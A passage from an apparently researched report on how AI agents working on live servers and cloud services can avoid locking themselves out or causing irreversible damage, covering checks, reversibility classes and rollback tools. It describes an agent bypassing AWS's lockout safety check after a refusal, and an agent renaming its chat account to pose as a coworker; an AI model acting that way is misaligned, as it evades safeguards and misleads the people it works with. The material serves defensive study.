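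When it is unclear whether a command depends on a condition, it is safer to list that condition as a precondition. An unnecessary precondition can make the planner reject a step that would have been fine, but any way back it finds will still work. If a necessary precondition is missing, the planner may find a way back that doesn't work.

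## What can an agent check on the real system before acting?

If a planner's model leaves out the control channel, the planner can approve a step that cuts it. An agent can catch some of these mistakes by checking the real server, where the channel exists even if nobody modelled it. The checks range from a syntax test that takes under a second to a full rehearsal of a restore, which can take hours. An agent can run the quick checks before every step, but it has to choose when to run the slow ones.

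### Syntax tests and dry runs

The command "sshd -t" checks the SSH service's settings for errors without restarting the service. It would have caught the misplaced time limit that locked rentierdigital out, but not the wiped login keys, because the settings can be valid even if nobody has a key.

Some syntax tests never contact the system. AWS's *put-bucket-policy* describes an option that validates a command's inputs and prints a sample response without sending a request. A pass shows that the command is well formed, but the agent may still lack permission to run it or have named the wrong target.

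A dry run goes further by comparing the command with the current settings and listing what would change. Terraform has one, called "plan", and so does ufw. But a dry run covers only the settings its own tool manages. If an agent uses ufw to preview removing A's rule, it sees a list of firewall rules without A, as the job requires. The list doesn't show whether the server has address B, because that isn't a firewall setting.

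Even when a service accepts the real command, the change may not do what the agent intended. Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) stores encryption keys, each with a policy that lists who may use and manage it. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, a statement in that policy has no effect if it leaves out the action or the resource it applies to. The web console reports this as an error, but the API accepts the policy. An agent using the API could therefore try to give a colleague emergency access and receive a success message, even though the new statement has no effect. Somebody has to try the access to find out whether it works.

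### Will the caller still have access afterwards?

KMS also checks part of the recovery path directly. When someone submits a new key policy, AWS requires the policy to let the same caller submit another one afterwards, so a caller who makes a mistake still has permission to correct it. A similar check on role assignments could have stopped Chittimalla from removing the last usable role on a cloud subscription.

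The caller can switch the check off by setting BypassPolicyLockoutSafetyCheck to true. AWS advises doing this only when the caller means to give up control of the policy, as a setup program might after handing a key to its administrators. The option is risky because an agent trying to finish its job may respond to a refusal by looking up the error, finding the option and trying again with the check off. The operator should leave this option out of the agent's tools.

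The check runs only when somebody changes the key policy, so it misses other ways of losing access. AWS's *Default key policy* gives the example of a policy that allows only one user to manage the key. If someone later deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the owner has to ask AWS Support for help. The default policy avoids this by giving control to the account, including its root user, which exists as long as the account does.

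Temporary logins create a similar problem. AWS advises people who work through a temporary session to pass the check by naming either that session or the account's root user in the policy. Agents often work through temporary sessions. A policy that names only the current session passes the check, but the agent loses access if its next session has a different name.

The check also covers only the authority to edit the policy, so an agent could pass it and still remove a backup server's permission to decrypt the backups. The agent can restore that permission, but only if it notices the mistake.

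S3, Amazon's file storage service, has a parameter that callers use to confirm that they want to remove their own permission to change a storage bucket's policy. It isn't available for directory buckets or, according to AWS's *PutBucketPolicy*, for Outposts buckets. The account's root user can read, replace or delete the bucket policy even if the policy explicitly denies it access. Only policies set on network endpoints or across an organisation can block this. So if an agent locks itself out of a bucket, a person with root access can usually restore its access, but the agent can't.

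### Five classes of action

Most tools have no lockout check, so the operator needs another way to decide which calls need more care. Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes scheme puts each call in one of five classes.

| Class | How far someone can undo the call | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act | List the firewall rules |
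| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then report it | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove an administrator's role |
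| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Email a customer |

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for a call to count as exactly restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deletion of PocketOS's database failed the second requirement because only Railway could restore the copy.

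A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4, a sensible default because a new tool's name reveals little about what it can destroy. A call's arguments can lower its class, but only if they match a narrowly defined safe form. A database query doesn't qualify just because it begins with "SELECT", the command for reading data, since it can also call functions that change data.

An operator can also lower a call's class to R1 by having the agent save the current state first. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The agent must confirm the save before making the call, and if the save fails, the call keeps its original class. Waghmare and Sufi's program enforces this procedure, but it doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. A saved copy can't lower the class of a call that sends information to outsiders.

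Other researchers classify actions differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible because the recipient may have read it. An operator who combines labels from both schemes could let an agent send emails that were supposed to need approval.

### A registry of 536 tools

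Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The registry puts 333 of the tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between them.

MCP already lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry for 118 of them. For 61 of those, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. MCP's marks also cannot show that a refund or cancellation is available.

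The registry is a draft, written with the help of AI. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry. Sufi rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the registry did, and six as easier. This wasn't an independent test, because Sufi is one of the scheme's inventors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

The two sets of ratings differ most on R1, the class in which an agent may change something and report it afterwards. This class matters most for unattended agents. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry lists as R1, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change or who could carry out the recovery. The answers depend on the particular system, so a general registry can't contain them. An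 operator should therefore check an R1 label against their own backups and permissions before relying on it.

*L3M*, a program for running agents, makes less use of human judgement. It works out each tool's label from the parts of the system that the tool's code can reach (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). If a tool is declared easier to undo than its effects allow, the program won't start. But L3M lets agents take some irreversible actions without review, such as sending code to a server that a person has already approved.

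None of these labels depends on whether the server has another working address. Waghmare and Sufi put access changes in R3, so removing A's rule would presumably be R3 both before and after the agent set up B. A person would get the same approval request whether the step was safe or would lock the agent out.

### More than one approval request per run

To measure how often their scheme would interrupt people, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, and counted the calls that would have required approval. The version they tested included a "session guard" against data leaks. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination.

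| Rule | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught in 29 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |

The scheme made nine more requests than the plain rule of asking before every write. It also caught 11 more attacks, all because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak. Catching leaks is useful for security but has little to do with keeping a way back. The 29 attacks are also a selected group, because Waghmare and Sufi left out 18 successful attacks in which they couldn't identify the harmful call.

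The scheme barely reduces the work of the people who approve these calls, because saving copies first removed only one request from the ordinary runs. Approvers would still receive about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, or more than one for every five calls the agent makes. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request, compared with 118 under the plain rule.

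Someone who has to answer requests this often is likely to start approving them out of habit, though the replay can't show how people would respond. The researcher working with Ash approved its "nuclear" option twice. Classes may help more by improving the requests than by reducing their number. A person can judge a request like "This removes a login route, and a new login at B succeeded ten seconds ago", but would need to know the server well to judge a bare firewall command.

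### Working out the way back first

A class indicates how hard an action is to undo but not how to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to find the undo steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving anything. Someone first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses or offsets it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR goes through them from last to first and looks up an undo step for each.

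Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensation scores less depending on what is lost, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The score for the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over every step *u* in π.

POLAR scores a sequence of undo steps by its lowest-scoring step, so nine perfect steps and one impossible one score 0. An average would give them 0.9, even though the agent couldn't get all the way back. POLAR refuses any change that scores below 0.80 or for which it can't find a complete undo sequence.

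Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and business. Average task scores rose in only eight combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. On the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, even though customers can have good reasons to request them.

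The improvements may not come from the undo sequences. Kang and colleagues tried a version that recognised only exact reversals. Their airline model contained none, so this version refused almost every change. It still did about as well as the full version on the airline tasks with one of the models, gaining 0.087 compared with 0.080 in the same set of tests. The task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

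The main results come from a version that refuses calls automatically, so nobody read a recovery sequence before approving a call. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for consent, but their records of its results conflict, so they don't compare it with the others. We still don't know whether seeing the recovery sequence helps people make better decisions.

POLAR's most serious weakness for server work is that it checks an undo step's conditions against the system as it is before the change. Suppose the agent wants to remove A's rule before B works, and the undo step is "restore A's rule", which requires a working login. The agent can log in before the change, so the condition holds, but the undo becomes unavailable as soon as the agent removes the rule. To catch this, POLAR would have to work out the state after the removal and check the condition there. It also never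 runs the undo steps.

### Trying the change on a copy

A simulation can show the state a change would produce without touching the live system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes Batfish, a program that network engineers already use to predict how a network would carry traffic under a proposed configuration before they apply it. On the example server's network, an agent could use such a program to check whether its own machine would still reach the server after each planned step.

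*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes a simulated network for an agent that responds to intruders. Cutting off an infected machine is a normal response, but that machine may also be the company's only DNS server or the one that checks everybody's logins. Before any such action, the system tries it on a simplified copy of the network, looks for failures that would spread, and attaches the results to the incident record. The agent must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes.

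How well this works is unclear. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how fast their system loads data, how accurately it detects intruders and how quickly it responds, but they report no test of the simulated network. Their breakdown of the system's typical 6.33-second response time includes no time for a simulation. They also don't describe running the rollback scripts on the copy. That would be useful, because a script that reconnects an isolated machine can't work if it has to reach the machine over the connection the agent has just cut.

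Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) provide better evidence in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*. They tested language models on repairing 231 faulty network configurations, some for networks of hundreds of routers. Each network had a list of requirements, such as "router A must be able to reach this address". The agent edited a working copy and, in one version of the test, could use Batfish at any point to check which requirements the copy met.

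| Model | Batfish during the repair? | Broken requirements repaired | Requirements newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

The percentages are shares of all requirements that were broken before or after the repair. Checking on a copy cut new damage by more than two-thirds for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, perhaps because the feedback made it more cautious. An agent that has to keep a way back should usually accept fewer repairs in exchange for less new damage.

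Asadli and colleagues note that this kind of analysis can't diagnose temporary faults, such as those that appear while routers adjust to a change. Like the programs that compute safe orders, it covers only the requirements someone has listed, so the agent's own access has to be on the list.

A copy also has to be separate from the live system, and it starts to go out of date immediately. Some databases let a program prepare changes privately and then publish them all together. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share a system, points out that most live systems don't offer this, including production databases that agents write to directly and other companies' services. An agent can test a change on a copy of such a system, but it can't merge the copy back. It has to make the change again on the live system, which may differ from the copy.

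### Rehearsing the restore

The check that takes the most work is carrying out the recovery before it is needed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that update themselves, calls for a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to go back to the previous version. Besides the old configuration, the agent may need the matching versions of its tools and APIs, the settings that turned features on or off, the request routing, and any steps that convert data back to an older format. A rehearsal can reveal that one of these was left off the list, because the recovery will often fail without it.

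A rehearsal can also show that a label is wrong. The registry listed a Git commit as restorable, but when Waghmare and Sufi ran the documented undo, it lost the record of an unfinished merge.

A rehearsal shows more when it closely matches the emergency. The drill that Railway recommends shows that the backup is readable and the procedure works, but not that the agent could carry out the procedure with its own credentials or reach the live server after a failed change. The rehearsal should use the login and route that would still be available after such a failure.

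Restoring a large database in full takes too long to repeat before every change. A one-terabyte backup that restores at 200 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes. The operator can instead rehearse the full restore on a schedule. Before each risky change, the agent can then check that a recent backup has finished and that nobody has altered the restore procedure since the last rehearsal.

Changes to settings are much easier to rehearse, and an agent can sometimes do so on the live server. After it has logged in at B, it can remove A's rule, put it back at once through B, and confirm that a new login at A succeeds. Then it removes the rule for good. The rehearsal takes a few extra commands and shows that the agent can restore A from B. Rehearsing this before B works would be reckless, because the first command would cut the agent off.

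### When the system changes after the check

An agent's checks can all pass and still be out of date by the time it acts. Suppose it logs in at B successfully, and then a colleague tidying up the firewall deletes B's rule. If the agent now removes A's rule, it locks everyone out. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Agents are prone to acting on outdated information because they pause to think between calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks and found that 56 had a point where an agent could act on something that had changed since it checked. They then combined the check and the action into a single tool call, so the model no longer had to read the result of the check before acting. In their tests on a chat system, this cut the average gap between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Rewriting the user's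 instructions to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53.

Shortening the gap between the check and the write still leaves time for the data to change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a role. Another program altered the data just before the agent's write. The share of attempts that ended in an unsafe write was 45.5%, both with a separate check beforehand and with no check at all.

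Both of the better methods make the check part of the write. The first blocks the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This stopped every unsafe write in the main tests, but it also blocked 80% of the writes where the change was harmless, such as an updated audit note. *Atomix* (2026), which groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, similarly starts again if anything the agent read has changed. The second method puts the safety condition into the write, for example "promote this snapshot only if its validation is still marked as passed". It also stopped every unsafe write in the main tests, and it blocked none of the writes where the change was harmless.

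Like planning models, conditions cover only the hazards somebody thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and the conditions stopped none of them. Version numbers are unreliable if the language model has to repeat them. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals, and some unsafe writes passed because the wrong number happened to match. The software around the model should record the number instead.

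AWS runs its key-policy check when it receives the new policy, so the agent doesn't have to run a separate test first. On the example server, the agent can get part of the same benefit from a short script that removes A's rule only if address B and its rule are both present. But the script can't include the most important test, a new login from outside. The agent should repeat that login right before running the script, ask colleagues to leave the firewall alone, and set a timer on the server to restore A's rule.

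Other checks stay valid for longer.

| Check | What can make the result out of date | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax test | An edit to the file | After every edit |
| Dry run | Any change to the settings it covers | Just before acting |
| KMS lockout check | Deletion of a user or role named in the policy | AWS repeats it for each new policy; check separately before deleting users or roles |
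| Reversibility class | A new tool version, new permissions or different arguments | When any of these changes; confirm the saved copy before every call |
| Recovery sequence | A change to anything the undo steps need | Just before acting |
| Simulation | A difference between the copy and the live system | When the live configuration no longer matches the copy |
| Restore rehearsal | New software, credentials or data formats | After such a change, and on a schedule |
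| New login at B | A change to the server or the network by anyone | Just before removing A |

The undo also needs a check, because it can wipe out a colleague's later work, just as a timed reversal can. Eisenach et al. define an undo so that it runs only if the system is still in the state the agent left it in.

A rollback also makes earlier check results unreliable. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a software project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If a recovery system then restores the old files but keeps the agent's record of the clean scan, the agent may release the malware as verified software. The same could happen on the example server if a timer restored the original settings after the agent had tested B. The agent would remember a successful login at an address that the server no longer had. After any rollback, it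 therefore has to repeat its checks before it removes A.

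## What do rollback tools for agents restore, and what do they miss?

An agent can pass every check before a change and still make things worse, perhaps because it has misdiagnosed the fault. Several research groups have built tools that return the system to an earlier state when this happens, but *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

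### STRATUS: keep a repair only if things are no worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. The agents work through Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair, and an undo agent reverses repairs that don't help.

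To judge a repair, STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

μ(*s*) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive. If each is 1, eight alerts, three broken agreements and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 12. A complete outage has infinite severity.

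A repair runs as a transaction, a group of commands that STRATUS either keeps or undoes as a whole. STRATUS records the state, runs the commands and scores the result. If the severity is no higher than before, it commits the transaction, which means keeping the changes. Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores the recorded state. The method rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
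- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- A transaction contains at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20.

They illustrate the rule with several repairs, including these two.

| Repair | Severity before | During | After the last command | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Install a new version that turns out to be bad | 15 | 24 | 30 | Abort | 15 |

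In the first repair, severity rises while programs move to other machines, but it ends below 12, so STRATUS keeps the change. In the second, the agent shuts down every copy of a service, installs the bad version and starts three copies. Severity ends at 30, twice its starting level, so the undo agent restores the old version.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never rises above its level at the moment of detection, at least in the states that other agents can see. Severity starts at that level, and none of the three possible steps can raise it any higher. Reading changes nothing. A transaction can commit only if severity is no higher at the end than it was at the start. If a transaction aborts, undo restores the earlier state exactly. The limit therefore holds however many repairs the agents try.

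In the proof, the states inside a transaction don't count as visible, because other agents never act on them. But customers do experience them. While the agent was installing the bad version, the service had no running copies.

To undo a transaction, STRATUS uses a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. Each item records a command and the state of the resource before the command changed it. Suppose the agent deletes a pod (a small group of programs that Kubernetes runs together) and then edits a service's settings twice. The undo agent reverses the second edit, then the first, and then restores the pod. Kubernetes makes this easier because it continually adjusts the running system to match a written description, so restoring the old description is often enough.

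STRATUS also replaces some destructive commands with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It refuses to run commands it has no way to undo.

### How much undo helped

STRATUS can undo a failed repair and try another, up to nine times. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this process to see what each contributed. The table shows their results for GPT-4o on repair problems from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench.

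| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | Average time on AIOpsLab | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 69.2% solved | 812 seconds | 50.0% solved |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% solved | 1,222 seconds | 50.0% solved |
| No retry | 15.4% solved | 73 seconds | 11.1% solved |

On AIOpsLab, an agent that retried without undo solved only one more problem than an agent that didn't retry. Failed repairs seem to have left the system harder to fix. But the AIOpsLab sample was small, at 13 problems, and undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the ITBench problems, the agent could clear the alerts by restarting the affected pods, so it had less reason to try destructive changes.

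GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got its first repair right in only two of the AIOpsLab problems. A newer model would probably get more right the first time and need undo less often. Undo also doesn't make up for a weak model, since GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 each solved only three of the 13 problems with the full system.

### A lockout can pass the severity test

The proof assumes that undo works, so it doesn't cover a step that disables the undo. The undo agent sends ordinary commands to Kubernetes. If a repair changes a network rule or permission that those commands depend on, the undo agent can no longer send them. In the example of the bad version, severity would stay at 30. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because a network rule can be changed back.

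A lockout might not trigger the undo. Suppose an agent using STRATUS's undo rule removes A's firewall rule on the example server before B works. Customers don't notice, so there are no new alerts, broken agreements or unhealthy machines. If a separate monitoring system supplies the severity score, the score stays the same, so the agent commits the change that caused the lockout.

An operator could add a term to the score that becomes infinite when a new login fails. STRATUS would then abort the change, but the undo agent still couldn't log in to reverse it. The undo therefore has to run on the server itself, as a timed automatic reversal does.

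The proof also assumes that the system does not change while agents only read from it. A real fault can spread during that time, so severity can rise above *b* even if no agent makes a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes inside an application or in outside services are hard to undo perfectly.

### Restoring the agent's conversation as well as its files

Rolling back the agent's own record along with the system is one way to keep the two consistent. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that restores the agent's conversation and the files in its workspace. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The tool restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint and adds the note.

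They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, leaving out one component at a time.

| What the tool did when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restored files and conversation, added the note | 87.8% |
| Restored files and added the note, kept the full conversation | 65.9% |
| Nothing; the agent carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Restored files and conversation, no note | 51.2% |
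| Restored the conversation and added the note, left the files alone | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than restoring nothing, presumably because the agent then relied on an account that no longer matched the workspace. In another test, Zhuang and colleagues had agents try again on 50 runs that had repeatedly failed. Agents that continued from the failed state completed 8% of them, compared with 30% for agents that could rewind.

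The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main test, the agent received feedback identifying the first requirement it had missed after each submission. An agent on a live system may get no such feedback and may not realise it should go back.

The note matters because a restored agent can easily make the same choice again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs to its first mistake. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before that mistake would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions may differ for server work.

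*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores such lessons in a separate memory that survives the rollback. This memory leaves out the agent's current state so it doesn't bring back claims that the rollback made false.

With DeepSeek-V3 on simulated science experiments, an agent using both rollback and the lessons completed 76.75% of tasks. An agent with only rollback completed 69.37%, one with only the lessons 70.48%, and an ordinary agent 67.89%. Rollback alone helped slightly in this test, whereas in Zhuang and colleagues' test, restoring everything without a note was worse than carrying on.

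The agent also needs a good checkpoint to return to. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Yu and colleagues try to choose the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, so the agent keeps as much finished work as possible.

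### Databases, running programs and unsent messages

AgentRewind restores only files and the conversation. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to running programs and remote databases. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine. Planarian saves the container's files and the memory of its programs from outside the container, so it can still restore the network settings if the agent breaks them.

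Planarian can't take a snapshot of a database that belongs to someone else, so it prepares to reverse each change. Before an SQL statement runs, Planarian copies the rows that the statement will change. Afterwards it records which rows were affected. The database treats all of this as one transaction, so a change can't go through without the information for reversing it. To roll back, Planarian works from the latest change to the earliest, restoring old values and deleting added rows. It blocks any request that it can't reverse. But reversing a change requires a working connection to the database, so an agent that breaks that connection can no longer undo its database changes.

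These precautions add little time. Saving the state after every request added 3% to the time for 50 database tasks and 1% for nine system-administration tasks in a terminal. Planarian saves only what has changed, mostly while the agent is waiting for the language model. A version that saved everything each time added 20% in the terminal tests. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent scored 15 times higher in a Mario game when it could go back, but a game level can be replayed, unlike events on a server, so this is weak evidence about servers.

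Another approach is to delay changes until they have passed a check. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a private copy of its files, and messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon then examines the whole task. For example, it can detect that a message to a team chat contains a summary of logs that included a secret key. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

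Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent would do something harmful, and Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm took effect. Versions of existing defences stopped 14. In tests based on five failed runs, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume. Rollback is fast because Cordon only has to discard a private copy.

Delaying an action works less well when the next step depends on the change being live. On the example server, the agent can't test a login at B while "allow B" is still waiting in the outbox. After releasing an action, Cordon can only record it or help compensate for it.

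SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a multi-agent planning system, relies on compensation from the start. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, it covers effects on outside services but not local files or running programs. The table compares all six tools.

| Tool | What it can restore or reverse | Where the undo runs | What it leaves changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Kubernetes resources that the agent changed | Commands to Kubernetes | Some data inside applications and outside services |
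| AgentRewind | Workspace files and the conversation | A layer between the agent and its workspace | Running programs and outside services |
| Yu and colleagues' method | The test environment and the conversation, while keeping lessons | A controller around the agent | Anything outside the checkpoint |
| Planarian | Files, running programs and database rows | Outside the container, and on the database server | Changes that bypass it |
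| Cordon | Uncommitted file changes and unsent actions | A service between the agent and its tools | Actions it has already released |
| SagaLLM | Effects on outside services | The services' own operations | Local files and programs |

### When someone else has made changes since

Waghmare and Sufi used small text files to test how an undo can avoid erasing a colleague's later work. An agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. Each way gave the same results for all four types of file.

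| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

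When a tool leaves the file alone, a person has to sort out the conflict, but no work disappears.

A similar problem can occur in Git, which records a project's history as a series of commits. An agent can undo its latest commit with a command that means "go back one commit". When a colleague had added another commit in the meantime, this command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented the mistake.

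In a SQLite database, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The agent's undo then deleted the table, including that row. This returned the database exactly to its original state, so a test that only compares the restored system with the starting state would have counted the undo as a success.

STRATUS assumes this kind of exact restoration. If its recorded state included a shop's order database, an exact undo would delete every order customers had placed during the repair. STRATUS reduces this risk by restoring only the resources the agent changed. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data its agent uses, which is reasonable for a private test database but not for a live shop. Waghmare and Sufi made their changes one after another, so they didn't test what happens when a colleague changes data during the rollback.

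### State that the undo command leaves out

An undo can also restore less than it appears to. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented undo for a Git commit worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge, the undo restored the files and the branch and lost only three markers that Git uses to track a merge in progress. Without them, the next commit looks like ordinary work and Git has no record that the second branch was merged in, which someone checking only the files would not notice.

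Git can also hold two unfinished versions of a file, one selected for the next commit and one still in progress. If an agent clears the selection and then selects the file again to undo that, Git selects the version in progress rather than the one selected before. To restore the earlier selection, the agent needs to have saved that version separately.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether text in a web form came back after an agent closed the tab.

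| Text in the form | Chromium, tab reopened | Firefox, tab reopened | Safari, tab reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Formatted-text editor, unsaved | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |

Reopening a closed tab is therefore a reliable undo only on some pages in some browsers. Restarting Chromium or Firefox lost the unsaved plain text as well. To be safe, an agent can save the text before closing the tab.

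Sometimes the agent gets back an equivalent resource with a new identity. When STRATUS deleted a failing pod on ITBench, Kubernetes started a replacement. The program injecting the test fault didn't recognise the new pod, so the fault went away. Chen and colleagues warn that this repair might not work on a real fault. A new identity can also cause trouble on a live system, where a monitor, or a firewall whose rules list the old address, could lose track of the pod.

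### Effects outside the checkpoint

In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent at a simulated company needed information from a coworker called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different coworker, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Rolling back the conversation would have removed the agent's mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but would have left the account with the wrong name.

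A rollback can cause an outside action to happen twice. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, runs into a problem and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The money has gone, but the restored conversation has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that current rollback tools allow this.

Services usually guard against duplicate requests with an idempotency key, a label attached to each request so that the service can ignore a repeat. But a language model writes the request anew each time. If software derives the key from the request's text, one changed word can produce a new key, and the service then processes the same payment twice.

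The record of outside actions therefore has to survive the rollback. Cordon keeps such a record, and after a crash it doesn't resend an action unless it has evidence that the first attempt never finished. AgentRewind uses a log to restore the conversation up to the checkpoint, without rerunning the actions in it. But it removes everything after the checkpoint, including the record of the payment, so the agent has to mention the payment in its note. Removing failed steps from the conversation helped in AgentRewind's tests, so it is probably best to remove them but keep a separate list of everything the agent has sent, paid or ordered.

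No rollback can make information secret again after an outsider has seen it. Sometimes an operator can make the information useless. If an agent publishes a password, the operator can replace it and check whether anyone used the old one. The operator can't do this with information like a customer's medical record, so the agent's only protection is to hold the message back until someone has checked it.

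### Where compensation is the best option

A refund or cancellation is usually the closest an agent can get to undoing a completed payment or confirmed booking. Compensating actions like these can also be better than restoring a snapshot when several people share the same data, because they reverse only the agent's own change.

Waghmare and Sufi tried this in SQLite. The database made the agent's update permanent before the tool returned, so its built-in rollback command had nothing left to undo. But they had saved the old value, and they used a command that restored it only on the condition that nobody had edited the row since. When a colleague had edited a different row, the command restored the old value and kept the colleague's edit. When the colleague had edited the same row, it left the newer value in place. Planarian's reversal restores old values on the assumption that there are no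 other writers, so it would presumably overwrite a colleague's edit to the same row. An operator who uses it on shared data should add the same condition.

Somebody has to write the compensation for each service, and so far Planarian's covers only SQL databases. Saving the old values made each database request take 1.3 times as long but added less than 0.3% to the total task time. Effects outside the software can matter much more than this delay. For example, refunding a customer doesn't reverse the fee their bank charged because their account was empty that week.

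An agent that charges a customer twice and then deletes its own payment credentials can't send the refund, even though the payment service would accept it.

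## How often do agents fail at this in benchmark tests?

A benchmark can produce a failure rate because, unlike a collection of accident reports, it gives every agent the same tasks and counts every attempt. Seven recent benchmark studies and one study of failed runs measure related problems, such as destroying data needed for a repair or abandoning a change halfway, but none reports how often agents lock themselves out.

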